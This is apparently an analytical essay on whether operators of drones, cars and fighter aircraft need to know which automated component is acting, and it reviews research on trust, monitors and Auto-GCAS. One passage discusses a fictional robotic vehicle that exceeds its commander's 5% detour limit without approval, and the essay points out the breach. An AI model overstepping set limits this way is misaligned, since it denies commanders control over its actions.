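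Supporters of showing the operator one system can reply that common software interfaces and tests limit how far the programs can differ. Both programs command the same aircraft through the same flight software. Before Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A, engineers from both companies ran extensive simulations and hardware-in-the-loop tests, according to Defence Leaders, and in February both programs completed the same test points. Military commanders already give the same order to different human pilots and accept some variation, because common training limits it.

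Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion helps to show what this reply requires. Let S be the pilot's single mental model of the drone, and let A and B be the drone's behaviour under the two programs. The pilot can use S for both without being confused if

traces(A) ∪ traces(B) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(A) ∪ failures(B) ⊆ failures(S).

The model has to allow everything that either program might do or refuse to do. A vague enough model can always meet this requirement. "The drone will either fly out or stay close" is true of both programs in the tanker example, but the pilot can't use it to decide where to put the fighter. The reply therefore succeeds only if the programs are similar enough for one model to be both correct and useful.

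A common interface can ensure that both programs receive an order in the same form, but not that they carry it out in the same way, because each can still choose its own tactics. Tests provide better evidence, but completing the same test points shows only that both programs can do a task. To show that they do it in the same way, testers would have to compare their behaviour directly.

Even a good result would leave some room for surprise. Suppose testers give 300 typical orders to both programs and find no difference that would matter to a pilot. If the programs really differed on 1% of orders, the chance of seeing no difference would be

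0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the testers could be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, though, a mission with 80 orders would have a 55% chance of including at least one on which the programs differ. This is close to the worst case that the test leaves open, and the real rate might be far lower. It also assumes that the test orders resemble those in combat, which is hard to ensure. And testers would have to repeat the comparison after each significant update, when one of the main purposes of A-GRA is to make updates frequent.

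One compromise would be to brief pilots on the differences before takeoff. If they already knew that the software on that day's flight stays closer to the tanker, they would not have to read a label during the fight. But this works only if the software stays the same until landing, and the February flight showed that it can now change during a flight.

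## The case for clear duties and guaranteed limits

When a drone changes software in mid-flight, the pilot's duty and the limits on what the drone will do can stay the same. If neither program can take the drone below a set height or fire without permission, and the pilot has to act only when prompted for a decision, the pilot can work with either program. On this view, which component is acting matters to engineers repairing faults and investigators explaining accidents, and both can find that out from a recording. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted in June, require vehicles to store safety-relevant data for oversight.

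The case for this view is strongest in emergencies. An operator with two seconds to react has no time to use a component's name, and an unconscious pilot cannot read it. A limit that the system enforces by itself protects both. The view also suits people with little training, such as car drivers, who may never learn the names of their vehicle's components.

### Three roles for the person in the driver's seat

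Engineers usually describe driving automation with the levels defined by the standards body SAE International, which run from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation. The levels describe the system, and the person has to work out what is left to do. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) starts from the person instead. Shi, in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, sets out its scheme of three driving modes, each tied to a role:

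| Driving mode | Role | Duty | SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Driver | Watch the road, supervise the system and correct it immediately when necessary | 1 and 2 |
| Automated | Fallback-ready user | Stay receptive to the system's requests and to evident vehicle failures, and take over when needed | 3 |
| Autonomous | Passenger | None | 4 and 5 |

A person's role changes with the mode, so the same person may be a driver, then a user, then a driver again on one trip. The handover from user to driver needs the most explanation. Under UN rules for Level 3 systems, the user has at least 10 seconds to take over after a request. BASt wants people to learn to get their bearings in the traffic before they switch the system off, because haste leads to errors.

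The scheme is for the general public, and Shi refers experts to the technical standards. A round table on automated driving at Germany's transport ministry has adopted it, and the car-safety body Euro NCAP and the German motoring association ADAC use it.

*Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025) tested whether a car's display can teach these roles. In the study, 37 BASt employees from outside its automotive engineering division watched short videos of displays for seven systems. Nineteen saw descriptive names, such as "Automated Mode", and for most systems a reminder of their duty, such as "You may disengage, remain available for takeover". The other 18 saw marketing-style names, such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders. Two of the seven systems involved remote operation during a Level 4 journey. The person in the car is then a passenger whether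 the software or a remote human is driving, so their duty stays the same when the acting component changes.

People who saw the descriptive names and reminders answered 73% of the questions about their role correctly, against 50% in the other group. They also scored higher on questions about who was performing the driving task, 68% against 53%. Their advantage was especially large for a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but still requires them to supervise. They scored 53% against 44% on questions about which activities the system allowed, such as napping or watching a film, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

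These results support telling people their duties, but they don't show that duties are more useful than component names, because no group saw component names. The names and reminders that participants did see changed together, so either could have produced the gain. The test was also easier than real use, because both groups had just read BASt's explanation of the roles and answered at a computer instead of in traffic. Even so, the better group got more than a quarter of the role questions wrong. Understanding of the Level 4 system was fairly low in both groups, although its user is a passenger with nothing to do.

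A still simpler scheme might help. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* proposes that consumers need only know whether they are "driving" or "riding". Few people would misunderstand either word, but neither fits a Level 3 user very well, because that user can do something else during the trip but may have to take over within seconds. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA distinguishes between "driver" and "fallback user" and asks regulators to make both roles clear and consistent. A driver who believes they are a fallback user will stop watching the road, which could be fatal.

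### How a monitor enforces a limit

A duty is only manageable if the system does not create dangers faster than the person can deal with them. Runtime assurance is a way to prevent this. A simple monitor, which engineers can verify thoroughly, watches a complex controller, which they cannot, and overrides it when necessary. It works in four steps:

1. The monitor tracks the vehicle's position and motion and predicts where it is heading.
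2. It compares the prediction with a boundary, which must leave enough room for an escape.
3. If the vehicle is about to cross the boundary, the monitor replaces or alters the controller's command.
4. Once the danger has passed, the controller gets its authority back.

The engineers have to show that the monitor will detect the danger in time and that its escape action will work, but they do not have to predict everything the controller might do. A company can then update the controller without changing the limit.

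Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, use a mathematical version called a control barrier function. Let h be a number that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary. The monitor allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that shrinks to zero as h does. The closer the aircraft gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the planner asks for a command û that breaks this rule, the monitor finds the nearest command u that obeys it, by minimising ‖u − û‖².

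Suppose h is the distance in metres to a forbidden zone, and α(h), the limit on approach speed, is 0.1h metres per second. An aircraft flying straight at the zone at 100 metres per second can continue until it is 1,000 metres away. At 500 metres it may approach at no more than 50 metres per second, so if it keeps its speed it must have turned at least 60 degrees away from the direct line. At the boundary it may only fly along the edge or away from it.

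Both the planner and the monitor shape this curve, so a display that named only one of them as acting would be misleading. The operator could still rely on the statement that the aircraft will stay out of the zone.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind in military flying is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high acceleration. Warnings do little for such pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, cites a review from 2005–06 which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed even though numerous ground-warning systems had been added.

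Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares its projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

The hard part was deciding when the system should take over. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team used time. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The team found that pilots would accept a takeover if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground, but would consider an earlier one a nuisance. The margin for all errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted manoeuvre had to fit within those 1.5 seconds, which is 375 metres of flight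 at 250 metres per second.

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked their aims as doing no harm, then not getting in the pilot's way, then avoiding the ground. Avoiding the ground is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots would switch off a system that often interrupted them, and it would then protect nobody.

Interviews with 15 test pilots suggest that this ranking was sensible. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that the lack of false alarms did most to earn the pilots' trust. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests and its choice of manoeuvre, which resembled what they had been trained to do. A pilot can learn all these facts about the system's behaviour without knowing how its algorithm works.

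Koltai, Ho and colleagues give a fuller account of the same programme in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. They asked pilots to choose the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with on Sheridan's ten-level scale. Most chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then reports. Their willingness to give up control is striking because pilots are professionally attached to it, but they still wanted to be told what the computer had done. Eleven pilots also drew how their trust had changed with experience. They tended to trust the system less than it deserved at first and to end up only slightly too sceptical.

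All 15 interviewees had flown Auto-GCAS and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this experience may have made the group unusually favourable to the system. The interviews took place before Auto-GCAS entered regular service on the F-16, and pilots who had no part in its development could react differently.

The pilots disagreed about how much the system should show in advance. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display and meet when the pull-up begins. Supporters said the arrowheads let pilots recover the aircraft themselves first. Opponents feared that pilots would use them to judge how low they could fly. Three of the 15 said Auto-GCAS would change the way they fly, and one pilot reported being more comfortable at lower heights.

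Pilots would have to fly far more boldly to cancel the benefit of Auto-GCAS. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. If the system achieved that, 2% of dangerous approaches would still end in a crash, so pilots would need to make 50 times as many of them to bring the number of crashes back to where it was. But the 98% is based on the mistakes of pilots who had no Auto-GCAS to count on, and pilots who treat the limit as a tool may get into situations the designers never tested.

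### A monitor that fails without warning

The Georgia Tech study by Agbeyibor and colleagues examined how people work alongside a good but imperfect monitor. Twenty-eight people acting as intelligence analysts sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and worked with an automated pilot to search a coastline for armed ships. Each enemy ship could damage the aircraft if it entered a zone around the ship. In one condition, the automated pilot flew a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to redirect it around the zones. In the other, the pilot used control barrier functions to avoid the zones by itself.

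With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage with or without the monitor. With more and faster ships, the monitor greatly reduced the damage, although missions took longer. The case for guaranteed limits should be strongest in this second situation, since a busy analyst has little attention left for watching the automated pilot.

Participants may have had a poorer grasp of the situation when the monitor was helping. At the higher workload, 70.3% of them passed a question about their surroundings when they had to steer around the zones themselves, but only 44.4% passed when the monitor did it. However, the questions were different. One was how many red targets had appeared, and the other, which may have been harder, was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how much people looked at their control station.

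The failures are more troubling. When several zones overlapped or closed in on the aircraft, the monitor sometimes could not find a command that satisfied all its constraints. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into the zones. Analysts who did not step in took damage, and their trust fell afterwards. Their duty had changed from classifying ships to rescuing the aircraft, but the display did not show this. They needed to know that the limit no longer held. Knowing which component was acting would not have helped them much, because the automated pilot was flying both before and after the failure.

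### Command by intent

In mission command, a military commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and the limits on how to achieve it, and subordinates decide the rest. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose treating military robots in a similar way, as an alternative to "meaningful human control", which they take to require direct oversight of a system and the ability to intervene.

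Under their proposal, the commander would have to understand the robot's performance envelope, meaning what it can and cannot do, before giving it a mission. The robot would then confirm the order and report its plan. The commander would also decide which events should prompt the robot to report back. Commanders would learn the robot's limitations through realistic training with it. They would not need to know which program inside the robot makes a given decision, and the robot might even divide its task among other machines.

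In a fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a robotic vehicle along a partly hidden route. Its orders are to put concealment before speed, to report if the risk of detection rises above normal, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle starts raising dust, it slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey time, and tells the commander it is doing this to stay hidden. This explanation in terms of the mission is enough for the commander to judge the change.

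A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance but is in a radio dead zone, so it goes ahead, and the commander approves the detour only once it is under way. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good initiative. It probably was, but the vehicle still exceeded the 5% limit. If the commander had arranged for an escort to meet the vehicle at a fixed time, the delay could have put the soldier in danger. A commander therefore has to know which limits a robot will always keep and which it may relax when it cannot reach the commander.

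The example is fictional, and its robot interprets its orders sensibly every time. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side and have no agreed way to define or measure a machine's. Until they have one, a robot's confirmation that it has received an order is weak evidence that it will carry out the order as the commander meant.

### When a symptom is enough

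The view assumes that people can respond correctly to a symptom without knowing its source. This is clearly true of a Level 3 car's request to take over. Heavy rain, a failed sensor or the end of the motorway may have prompted it, and in each case the user should look at the traffic and then drive.

The unexplained left turn is less simple. Whichever of the five sources caused it, a sensible first response is to avoid steering against it, so the assumption can hold for the first few seconds. It can fail over the next few minutes, when the right response depends on the source.

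Guaranteed limits can make it hold more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of unexpected turns are correct and 5% come from faulty software. Letting a correct turn run costs nothing, but letting a faulty one run costs 100. Stopping a correct turn costs 20, and stopping a faulty one costs nothing. An operator who cannot tell them apart should let every turn run, at an average cost of

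0.05 × 100 = 5.

An operator who always knew the source would lose nothing, so that knowledge is worth 5 units per turn. If a monitor stops each faulty turn before it does more than 10 units of harm, the average loss falls to 0.5, and knowing the source is worth only a tenth as much. If the monitor fails in one faulty turn out of ten, the average loss rises to 0.95. The limit is therefore a good substitute for knowing the source only to the extent that the monitor works.

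The sum also holds only if the operator's response would stop the turn whichever component caused it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pulling back on the control column stopped the autopilot from trimming the aircraft but did not stop MCAS. Clear duties are of little use to a pilot if the action they require stops only one of the possible causes.

People may fail to perform a duty even when it is clear and would work. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that a driver may know that they have to watch the road and still answer a text message. A driver who is mistaken about the mode may also do the right thing, by luck or because the car's display prompted it. Designers can therefore have the display prompt the right action directly, as "Please drive yourself!" did in the BASt experiment. All 19 people who saw that message understood it, but so did 17 of the 18 who got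 the same request without the words.

Operators also have to decide over time which systems to keep using, so they need to know which one did what. Koltai and colleagues heard a rumour that Auto-GCAS did not work, which had started after an aircraft without it crashed. Other pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system, partly because several systems had similar names.

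## Does one faulty component lower trust in the others?

The pilots who passed on the rumour about Auto-GCAS presumably did not know which systems the crashed aircraft carried. People who can tell the components apart may instead judge each one on its own record (component-specific trust), but one component's errors may still change their trust in the others (system-wide trust). Naming the acting component is much less useful if trust is system-wide, because an operator who trusts every component equally will check good and bad ones equally often, with or without a label.

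### Separate trust in a simulated factory

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem sometimes failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. According to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), a major finding was that trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

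These participants had good conditions for learning which part was at fault. They worked with the plant over several days, whereas people in most later experiments used the system for about an hour or less. They could also switch a subsystem to manual control.

In a 1996 study by Muir and Moray that used a similar plant, distrust of one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate component. However, FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication attempt as a failure because the new data did not fit the original patterns. This mismatch may not extend to the finding about separate components, but it is a reason for some caution about the early results.

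### From two gauges to eight

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite. Their participants combined their experience of two automated aids into one estimate for the whole system. The 36 participants did a tracking task that stood in for flying a drone while watching two gauges for signs of failure. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, give the reliability levels as 100%, 85% and 75%, and note that participants were free to ignore an aid's advice.

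A simple formula covers both kinds of trust. Let rᵢ be the reliability an operator has seen from component i, and let r̄ be the average across all the components. Trust in component i is then

Tᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + w r̄,

where w measures how far trust spreads. At w = 0, trust is fully component-specific. At w = 1, which is roughly what Keller and Rice found, every component gets the same trust. If one aid is 100% reliable and the other 75%, an operator with w = 1 trusts both at 87.5%, which is too little for the good aid and too much for the bad one.

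With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half of the system, so people had some reason to pool their trust across the aids. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one, and removed the second task. The imperfect aid missed failures instead of raising false alarms, but it still lowered trust in the others. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust. Agreement is a measure of behavior, so this evidence doesn't rely on participants' own ratings of their trust.

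*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, in which seven aids were perfect and one was 70% reliable. For some participants the bad aid raised false alarms, and for others it missed real failures. The researchers measured compliance (acting when an aid reports a failure) and reliance (leaving things alone when it reports none). Both types of error affected how people treated the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect on both measures. One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts the operator, while a miss can go unnoticed. Removing nuisance alarms from one component may therefore also protect trust in the others.

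Under the formula, full pooling would put trust in all eight aids at 96.25%. Each good aid would lose less than 4 points, while the bad one would gain more than 26. In a large system, then, the main risk from pooling would be too much trust in the faulty component. But a plain average may be the wrong model, since people may well give a failure more weight than a success. In that case, the good components would lose more than 4 points.

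Pooling can also make people worse at the task. Lopez and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study by Bean, Rice and Keller in which people with system-wide trust performed worse with every subsystem, whether it was reliable or not. Other studies in their review found slower responses and more checking of subsystems that were working well.

In Jackson's (2026) thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants watched two drones travel to their goals while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, participants trusted and used the other drone less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

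### When distrust ought to spread

Rice and colleagues found that one component's failure can lower trust in others even when people only read about it. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation controlling them had failed and that there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens from −3 to +3. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings to the other devices as well as the masks. A second survey, of 120 people, used a scenario about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full. Trust in devices such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes also fell.

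Of the traits the researchers tested, only how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail predicted who lost trust in the working devices. It explained 21% of the variation in lost trust in the first survey and 18% in the second. Age, income, education and experience with automation did not predict it. Testing so many traits at once can produce a chance finding, but the same predictor appeared in both surveys.

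A passenger who trusts the landing gear less after the masks drop is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose one aircraft in ten is badly maintained. Any given device fails on 5% of flights in a badly maintained aircraft and on 0.5% in a well-maintained one. Before anything has gone wrong, the chance that a particular device will fail is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095.

Once one device has failed, the chance that the aircraft is badly maintained rises from 10% to 0.005 / 0.0095, or about 53%. The chance that another device will fail is then

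0.53 × 0.05 + 0.47 × 0.005 ≈ 0.029,

which is three times what it was. The first failure is evidence about the second device because both may have the same cause.

In most of the laboratory experiments, it would be wrong to infer from one aid's errors that the others are less reliable, because the researchers set each aid's reliability separately, but participants did not always know this. Real components often share a cause of failure. Four drones running the same target-recognition software will tend to make the same mistakes, so an operator who sees one of them misidentify a truck should trust the others less on trucks. The route planner and the collision-avoidance system on one aircraft have less in common, but both will go wrong if they depend on a faulty position sensor. An operator therefore needs to know what the components share as well as which one acted.

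### Feedback and visible differences

Researchers have tried several ways to keep trust in one component separate from trust in the others. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) tried giving people the facts about each component in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. Shaw (2022) describes the work more fully in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*. In the study, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones that flew to their targets without help. Software then labelled each target as enemy or friendly, and the student could accept the label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds.

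All four drones were always right for some students, but for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students in each group learned every drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after each answer, while the rest had to work out the drones' accuracy themselves.

Students with a faulty drone and no information gave all four drones, including the faulty one, similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. Information helped students rate the drones differently, but Shaw found that it did not improve their performance. Walliser and colleagues report that a faulty drone still made informed students less accurate, more likely to check a label and slower when they did. These students also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were never wrong.

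The most telling result is that informed students checked photographs of the three perfect drones' targets, which could add nothing to the accuracy figures they already had. Either they did not quite believe the figures or they found it easier to apply one habit to all four drones. Each needless check took at most 2.5 seconds here, but the total time lost would grow with the number of drones and the length of each check.

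Shaw also suggests that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the components do different things. The four drones in this experiment all did the same job in the same way, so students may have had trouble believing that only one of them was flawed.

Lopez and colleagues describe a study in which Kluck and colleagues tried making the drones look different. Half of the participants worked with four similar drones, and the other half with drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust spread between drones in both groups, as measured by ratings and by how often people complied with a drone's advice. Presumably, participants saw the differences but still thought of each aircraft as just another drone. Giving each component its own colour or icon on a display may also fail to stop trust from spreading if the components otherwise seem alike.

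### One voice against four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would judge components more separately if each one seemed like an individual. They built a simulated smart home in which 82 students set the brightness of lights in four rooms. Students could adjust a room's lights by hand with sliders or delegate the room to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

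During the first 12 trials, the lights always worked. During the next 48, the living-room automation succeeded 60% of the time, while the automation in the other three rooms never failed. The assistant announced each success or failure by voice. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
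|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials delegated, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Trials delegated, average of other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Both groups lost trust in the living room. Trust in the other rooms did not change significantly in the four-voice group, but it rose by almost 20 points in the one-voice group, the opposite of the usual spread of distrust.

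Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust, because the students changed their view of three rooms where nothing had changed. A simpler explanation is that the one-voice group may just have been correcting its trust as it gained experience, since a rating of 46 was far too low for lights that had worked every time. Lopez and colleagues see some merit in this explanation but prefer their own.

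The best argument against simple correction is that the four-voice group went through the same 48 trials without any such rise. But the groups may have had different experiences, because an assistant reported on a room only when the student had delegated it. In the second stage, one-voice students delegated each reliable room about 24 times on average, compared with about 17 times for four-voice students, so they heard more reports of success. Lopez and colleagues dismiss exposure as an explanation because the number of voices had no statistically significant effect on use (p = 0.295). That result does not show that use was equal, and the averages are quite far apart. The greater trust could also have caused the greater use.

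The experiment had no group for whom all four rooms stayed reliable. Without one, researchers cannot tell how much trust would have risen through practice alone, and so cannot choose between the two explanations.

Under either explanation, the study is not good evidence that separate voices stop distrust from spreading, because distrust did not spread in the one-voice group either. The one-voice students also ended up better at telling good automation from bad, rating the reliable rooms 44 points above the living room, compared with 18 points for the four-voice students. Trust in each component can stay steady and still be badly calibrated if it started at the wrong level.

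A third possibility is contrast, where a good component looks better beside a bad one, which corresponds to a negative w in the formula. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, studied this in a simulated search of an office building, where participants worked with two agents of different reliability. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each agent's actual performance, but the other agent still biased their judgement. The size and direction of the bias depended on whether they believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. Operators might well make a similar comparison when a single voice reports success in the kitchen and failure in the living room.

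Individuals also differ. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a study by Chung and Yang, who looked at how each participant judged one agent in the presence of another. Some let trust spread, some kept it separate, and some showed contrast, which was less common than spreading. An average can hide these differences. If trust in a reliable component fell by 10 points for half of a group and rose by 10 for the other half, the average would not change, and the group would wrongly appear to have kept its trust separate.

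### Experienced pilots

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers. Lyons, who had earlier studied test pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS, tested experienced fighter pilots. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 took part, including some who had flown the F-16 or F-35. Each pilot went through six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator with four drones modelled on Collaborative Combat Aircraft. All the drones worked properly in two scenarios, and one drone made an error in each of the other four.

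In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty drone fell behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report this, after which an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike an important ground target and rated each drone on seven-point scales.

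The faulty drone took more mental effort to manage than the reliable ones, but it did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. In some scenarios the researchers mixed two types of drone, called SNAKE and LION, and suggested that they had different capabilities, but this made no significant difference. Unlike Kluck's participants, these pilots apparently did not let their trust in one drone affect their trust in the others. Neither study's result depended on whether the drones seemed different from one another.

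A sample of 13 can reveal a large fall in trust but may easily miss a moderate one. Suppose the researchers average each pilot's ratings of the reliable drones, once for the scenarios with a faulty drone and once for those without, and take the difference. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin of error on their mean is

2.18 × s / √13 ≈ 0.6s.

If s is one point on the seven-point scale, an average difference close to zero would rule out a true fall of one point but not one of half a point. The researchers measured each pilot repeatedly, which makes each pilot's average more precise, but a small group may still not represent fighter pilots in general. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study with different people and in different settings.

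Which drone pilots choose for the strike is a useful check on what they say, but it shows only which drone they preferred. A pilot who now trusted all four drones a little less would still choose the best of them.

The error was also unusually easy to assign. The pilots could see the drone fall out of formation, and any who missed it soon heard about it. They could keep trust separate because they knew which drone was at fault. The operator whose aircraft makes an unexplained left turn has five possible causes to consider, and a pilot's experience may help less there.

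### Swarms and shared results

Keeping a separate record for each member becomes impractical when a system has dozens or hundreds of them. In a robotic swarm, each member adjusts its movements to those of its nearest neighbours, and the operator usually sees the behaviour of the whole. In an online study, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) showed people swarms in which varying numbers of members had degraded. The more members had degraded, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers controlled for how well it acquired targets. People also thought that more degraded swarms were worse at holding together, avoiding obstacles and exploring efficiently.

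An operator who abandons a swarm because some members look broken may give up a system that still works. But some loss of trust is reasonable, since a swarm with many damaged members has fewer to spare, and a degraded member can disturb its neighbours. The experiment measured trust in the swarm as a whole, so it cannot show whether people distrusted the healthy members. Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers display both the swarm's performance and its health, which would let an operator see when a damaged swarm is still doing its job.

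Even with two components, people can blame the wrong one when they see only the combined result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Once a minute, DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to use to protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player had five aircraft and made the final decision. Games lasted up to seven minutes, and the consequences of a decision might not appear until the player had made several more.

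Both advisers gave imperfect advice. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, contrary to DefenseAI's advice. But after a bad game, players often changed the timing of their attack instead. Among those who kept the same defensive strategy, players who had attacked early were much more likely to change their attack timing after a bad game than after a good one. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players corrected the wrong part of the plan and assigned responsibility to the wrong adviser.

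Labels alone did not solve the problem. Players could see the names DefenseAI and OffenseAI, so they knew which adviser had made each recommendation, but they did not know which recommendation had made them lose. Parakh and Feigh partly acknowledge a more charitable explanation. Both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed the attack kept more in reserve for defence. Such a player may have correctly identified the defence as the problem but chosen a poor remedy. The researchers inferred blame from what players did in the next game, but a player could delay the attack after blaming either the attack or the defence.

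Software that checks other software can behave similarly. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents could verify one another's work. After one agent had proved unreliable, agents running on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models also re-checked the others more widely. The samples were very small, with 10 runs that included a disruption and 5 that did not, and a model's rate of checking is not the same as a person's trust. The practical effect is similar, however, because one bad component leads to more verification across the whole system. If an orchestrator then combines the results into a single answer, the user may notice only a slower response and not know which agent caused it.

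### What favours separate trust

Long exposure has the most consistent support. Lopez and colleagues found only three studies that ran over several days, two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan. All three are among the few that found component-specific trust. No one had directly tested whether people move from system-wide to component-specific trust as they gain experience, but there is a statistical reason to expect it. The number of actions an operator must see from each of two components to tell their reliabilities p and q apart is roughly

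n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For components that are 95% and 99% reliable, n is about 280. Laboratory aids that fail 30% or 40% of the time reveal themselves much sooner, and people still pooled them. With more realistic components, an operator who has seen only a few dozen actions has little basis for separate trust, and a shared estimate may be the sensible starting point.

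Being free to refuse an aid probably also helps operators judge each component separately. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people who have to rely on automation to keep up may have no real choice but to treat it as a whole. This fits the pasteurisation plant, where participants could run a subsystem by hand. But an operator needs a workable alternative to the component as well as permission to overrule it. Keller and Rice's participants could ignore either aid, but a simultaneous tracking task left them little attention for checking the gauges themselves.

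The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Time pressure makes it harder to judge each component separately, and many of the studies in which one faulty component lowered trust in the others had a time limit, a difficult task or a second task. But the same thing happened when Rice and Geels gave participants only one task. It apparently did not happen with the fighter pilots, who had to monitor four drones from a cockpit. Removing time pressure may therefore help but not be enough, and expertise may partly compensate for time pressure.

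The evidence that expertise matters comes mostly from those 13 pilots, but they also differed from the students in having a realistic task and seeing an error that was brief and easy to trace. An experiment that gave pilots and students the same drones and the same faults would separate the effect of expertise from the effects of the task and the error. It could also include faults with no obvious source, which an indicator of the acting component is meant to help with.

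Pilots will have trouble getting long exposure to a component on aircraft whose mission software changes often. A significant update can make the component's old record misleading. A pilot who sees ten of its decisions per flight would then need 28 flights with the new version to collect 280 observations, and the next update might arrive before then.

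## Do drivers know which driving functions are active?

Drivers face much the same problem as pilots whose software keeps changing, because the rules can differ each time they rent or buy another car. A car that partly drives itself usually uses two separate components. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, while lane-keeping assistance helps to steer. With both on, the car is at Level 2, and the driver must still supervise. Either component can switch off while the other stays on.

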